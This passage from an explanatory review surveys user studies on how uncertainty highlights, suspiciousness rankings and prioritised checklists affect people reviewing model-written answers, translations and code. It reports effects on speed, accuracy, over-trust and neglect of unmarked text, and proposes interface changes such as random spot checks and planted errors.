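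The list may have kept students from fixing a symptom without fixing its cause, a benefit the times don't measure. Several students without the list made the Tetris symptom disappear by changing the rotation code but left the real fault in place, and nobody who used the list did this. A reviewer of the bridge briefing would make the same mistake by changing 64 years of service to 67 and leaving the wrong opening year.

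#### Does a better rank help?

Parnin and Orso tested this with ten more students. They moved the Tetris fault down from place 7 to place 35 and the NanoXML fault up from place 83 to place 16 for half of the students. Neither change had a significant effect, but with five students in each group, only a very large effect would have been significant. Four students also got around the worse Tetris ranking by starting from the third statement on their list, which was in the same function as the fault.

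Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, reached the opposite conclusion in a larger study. They gave 36 professional developers real bugs from four Java projects, four bugs each. They made up lists of ten statements instead of running a real tool, and put the faulty ones at random in the top or bottom half.

| List | Bugs fixed | Average time per fixed bug |
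|---|---|---|
| Fault in places 1 to 5 | 98% | 11.4 minutes |
| Fault in places 6 to 10 | 94% | 16.4 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26.5 minutes |

All the differences in time were significant. Three quarters of the developers with a list read the first five statements in order, but only a third read the first six in order. This fits an earlier survey of 386 practitioners, *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (Kochhar, Xia and colleagues, 2016). Xia and colleagues report that about 74% of those practitioners would call a tool successful if it put the faulty code in the top five.

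This is better evidence about rank than five students per group can provide, but the lists were unrealistically good. The fault was always in the top ten, whereas DStar ranked it that high for only 39% of the real bugs that Pearson and colleagues tested. The other statements in each list were random picks from the code the tests had run, so they were probably easier to dismiss than a real tool's false alarms.

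Experience may also explain some of the disagreement. According to Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun's (2024) summary of the studies, fault localisation doesn't help non-experts fix bugs faster and can make them worse at detecting faults, but it can speed up experts and developers in industry.

Both studies found that false alarms quickly discouraged people. One of the professionals checked the first few statements carefully, found nothing wrong with them and stopped using the list. Several students gave up on the NanoXML list in the same way. Its fault was ranked 83rd in a program of 4,408 lines, which is in the top 2% but far below the point where most people stop reading. Parnin and Orso therefore recommend judging a ranking by absolute rank instead of percentages. In a report with 500 claims, the top 2% is ten claims, twice as many as most developers read in order.

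### Doubt about words, steps and whole answers

Reviewers of model answers usually see uncertainty shown as marks or scores attached to the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing it. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Before giving their own answer, they could open the links in the model's answer or search the web.

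The first group saw no sign of doubt. The second saw a red background behind words the model had given a low probability. The third saw a diagram connecting the model's main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. The last group saw one percentage for the whole answer. In the table, a dash means no significant difference from the first group.

| Doubt shown for | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
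|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | – | – | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | – | – | 61.7% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. With word marks, participants agreed with the model more often both when it was right (88.6%, up from 82.7%) and when it was wrong (57.3%, up from 51.7%). Because half of the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out. Only the second effect matters for a reviewer whose job is to find errors, and it is harmful because the reviewer would miss more of them.

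Surprisingly, marks of doubt may make people more trusting. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks provide "local reassurance". This may be because most words in an answer are unmarked, so the answer looks mostly safe.

The study can't isolate the effect of granularity, because the three displays also differed in other ways. The word marks came from the model's probabilities, while the other percentages came from asking the model how sure it was. The uncertainty about steps appeared in a separate diagram, so the result may not apply to sentences highlighted in the text. Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't correct the scores for models' tendency to be overconfident, and people might respond differently to more accurate scores.

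### A prioritised list of things to check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to reviewing a briefing. Their 18 participants each reviewed two model-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, with five checks for each text. For one text, every sentence had a label rating its support as low, medium or high. For the other, participants used U-Lens, which highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages and lists them with the most doubtful first. It also explains what might be wrong with each one and suggests how to check it.

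The same calibrator produced the sentence labels and most of the U-Lens scores. It is a small statistical model that uses word probabilities and similar signals to estimate whether a piece of text is supported.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted checks, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handover note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

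Every difference was significant except the one in judgement accuracy. (An average of 1.75 isn't possible with 18 people but is with 16, so these figures may leave out two participants.)

Nearly every item participants checked with U-Lens was a real error, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of them. If they had judged 67.5% of items correctly in both conditions (the midpoint of the two figures), and had been equally accurate on true and false items, they would have recognised about 3.3 errors per text with U-Lens and 2.2 with the labels. This gain is substantial, but smaller than the drop in wasted checks suggests.

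Mei and colleagues had annotated the errors in every text but did not report how many were left in, so the study provides no missed-error rate.

Reviewers using the rankings compared earlier will also miss more errors if their judgement is imperfect. If a reviewer recognises 72.5% of the errors they check, SpanUQ's missed-error rate at a 20% budget rises from 45% to 60%, and the rate for random checking rises from 80% to about 86%.

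The gains can't all be due to the order of the list, because U-Lens also added explanations and advice. The sentence labels were also based on less accurate scores than U-Lens used, which put them at a disadvantage regardless of how they were displayed. In tests, the calibrator gave an unsupported item a worse score than a supported one 72% of the time for words and phrases, but only 65% of the time for whole sentences.

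### Highlighted translations

Professional translators often correct machine translations, and some tools highlight the words that are probably wrong. In Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, 24 translators corrected translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts. A quarter of the translators saw no highlights. The others saw highlights from one of three sources:

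- a model trained on errors that people had marked
- the translation model's own uncertainty
- the edits that at least two of three other translators had made to the same text, which served as a near-ideal highlighter

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to the same person's speed on later texts without them. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts, some by a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Translators may have to check a technical term when they see a highlight in a medical text, while a highlight in a post often marks a clumsy phrase that takes seconds to fix.

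General quality scores barely differed between the groups. But Sarti and colleagues had planted 13 serious errors, for example by deleting a "no" or replacing the name of an enzyme. Translators with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without. Anyone who tests marks on model answers should therefore count serious errors separately, since an average quality score can hide such a difference.

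Most of the translators, including those who saw the near-ideal highlights, said that the highlights did not improve their speed or their work. Some called them "more of an eye distraction". Making highlights more accurate may not be enough to make people want them.

### Neglect of unmarked text

When a tool marks some sentences as doubtful, reviewers can easily treat the others as already checked. Six of the 18 people who used U-Lens worried that it broke up their reading or drew their attention away from unmarked text. One admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Another said they would never verify a factual error in a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked.

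These are opinions, but QE4PE allows a rough measurement. It reports how often translators edited highlighted text, how much more often they edited it than the rest, and how translators without highlights edited the same text. The table gives the share of characters edited, calculated from these figures. Each range covers the three types of highlight.

| | Translators who saw no highlights | Translators who saw them |
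|---|---|---|
| Dutch, highlighted text | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| Dutch, other text | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian, highlighted text | 11–18% | 25–37% |
| Italian, other text | 3–4% | 8–14% |

The Dutch figures suggest that highlights led translators to neglect the rest of the text. Translators who saw highlights edited the highlighted passages about as much as translators who didn't, but edited the rest only a little over half as much. In the Italian figures, translators who saw highlights edited everything more. With only three translators for each combination of language and highlight, personal habits could explain both patterns. Some of the edits missing from the Dutch texts may also have been unnecessary. Neglect could be worse among reviewers who, unlike translators, don't have to read every sentence.

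Neglect of unmarked text is most dangerous for recurring errors. Suppose that a method based on repeated answers marks the errors in S3 and S7 of the bridge briefing but misses the recurring one in S9. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a reviewer without marks finds each error 50% of the time, while a reviewer with marks finds a marked error 70% of the time and an unmarked one 20% of the time. With marks, the reviewer finds 1.6 of the three errors on average, up from 1.5, but the chance of finding the error in S9 falls from 50% to 20%.

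More generally, let c be the share of errors that the tool marks. Let m and u be the chances of finding a marked and an unmarked error, and b the chance of finding any error without marks. Marks reduce the missed-error rate only if

c × m + (1 − c) × u > b

With the invented figures, the tool helps only if it marks more than 60% of the errors. SpanUQ, the best method in the earlier comparison, covers 55% of errors when it marks a fifth of the text.

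### Marks in place of checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps used it as a kind of internal verification and felt less need to look elsewhere. Twelve people in that group said afterwards that they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five of those who saw a single percentage and four of those who saw word marks. One explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. That is a poor reason to skip a search, because the model under review produced both the information and the percentages.

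The figures also allow a more favourable interpretation, because most of the fall in searching seems to have come from questions the model answered correctly. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 34% of the questions the model got wrong, but on only 16% of those it got right. People who saw no display searched on 34% of all questions, with no significant difference between the two kinds. The fall in link-clicking was larger and probably affected both kinds of question.

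Less checking didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but checking may not have helped much on such hard questions. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

### Losing sight of the whole

A reviewer who jumps from one doubtful phrase to the next may never read the document from beginning to end. Some problems, such as a missing fact or a conclusion that doesn't follow, only show up in a full reading. One U-Lens participant said their understanding of the text became "rather fragmented" and that it would suffer if the task needed more than fact-checking.

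Parnin and Orso make a similar point about code. A debugger steps through statements in the order they run, but a list sorted by suspiciousness puts unrelated statements next to each other, and programmers struggle to understand what the program is doing.

A tool can counter some of this by marking relations as well as facts. U-Lens also highlights possible conflicts within and between sentences, and one participant said this drew their attention to the logic connecting two events in a passage that had seemed fine. Participants wrote better handover notes with U-Lens, but Mei and colleagues graded the notes on how well they described the checks and the remaining doubts, and a reviewer can describe those without understanding the whole text.

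### Changes to the interface

#### Random unmarked sentences

One way to keep reviewers from neglecting unmarked text is to mix a few randomly chosen unmarked sentences into the list of marked ones, without telling the reviewer which they are. The reviewer then has a reason to judge each item on its merits, and also checks some of the unmarked text.

In the SpanUQ results, after a reviewer has checked the top fifth of the ranked spans, 10.5% of the rest are wrong. Ten random checks of the rest would therefore find about one error, while ten checks from the next fifth of the ranking would find nearly two.

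Random checks also help the reviewer judge the reliability of the text the tool left unmarked. If 10.5% of that text is wrong, ten checks have a 67% chance of finding at least one error. Finding no errors in ten checks is weak evidence of reliability, since this would still happen 5% of the time if 26% of the unmarked text were wrong. A team that pools 100 clean checks from many briefings can rule out an error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, so the method probably works better for auditing a team's briefings than for testing a single document.

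Neither U-Lens nor QE4PE mixed in random sentences, so neither shows whether doing so would make reviewers read the rest more carefully.

#### Planted errors

Planted errors, like those in QE4PE, could be used to measure directly how much reviewers neglect unmarked text. A team could insert a few known errors into unmarked sentences, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before releasing the document. The team would risk leaving one in by mistake. The method has some support, since in QE4PE it revealed a benefit of highlights that the general quality scores did not show.

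#### A full reading

Mei and colleagues propose letting users switch between checking the marked items and reviewing the full response. They also want tools to show clearly what they have and haven't checked. They tested neither idea. A stricter version of the switch would hide the marks until the reviewer has read the document once. This should help with both neglect and fragmented reading, but would lose some of the time the marks were meant to save.

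#### Explanations and filters

Many of the programmers in Parnin and Orso's study wanted to know why a statement was on the list. U-Lens gives such explanations, and 17 of the 18 participants said they helped them see what was in doubt. Eight also complained that there was too much text or that parts of it overlapped. Participants chose the tool's first suggestion for checking an item in only 43 of 90 cases, so they weren't following its advice blindly. U-Lens changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations contributed.

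Filters can make a low-ranked error easier to find. Parnin and Orso found that searching the NanoXML list for a word such as "colon" or "prefix" would have put the fault among the first five results instead of 83rd. This is a best case, because they already knew the answer. A reviewer who suspects the dates in a report could filter its claims in the same way.

A control that hides the weaker marks is not enough by itself. The word display in Villavicencio and colleagues' study had one, and participants still accepted more of the model's answers.

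#### Evidence for every verdict

A tool can make it harder for reviewers to rely on the marks instead of checking by refusing to close an item until they have attached an outside source. Zhang and colleagues imposed this rule on the annotators who checked SpanUQ's spans. U-Lens participants had to record a judgement and a reason for each of their five checks, but they could base the judgement on their own knowledge or on another model's answer. The requirement was the same with the sentence labels, so the study doesn't show what difference the requirement made.
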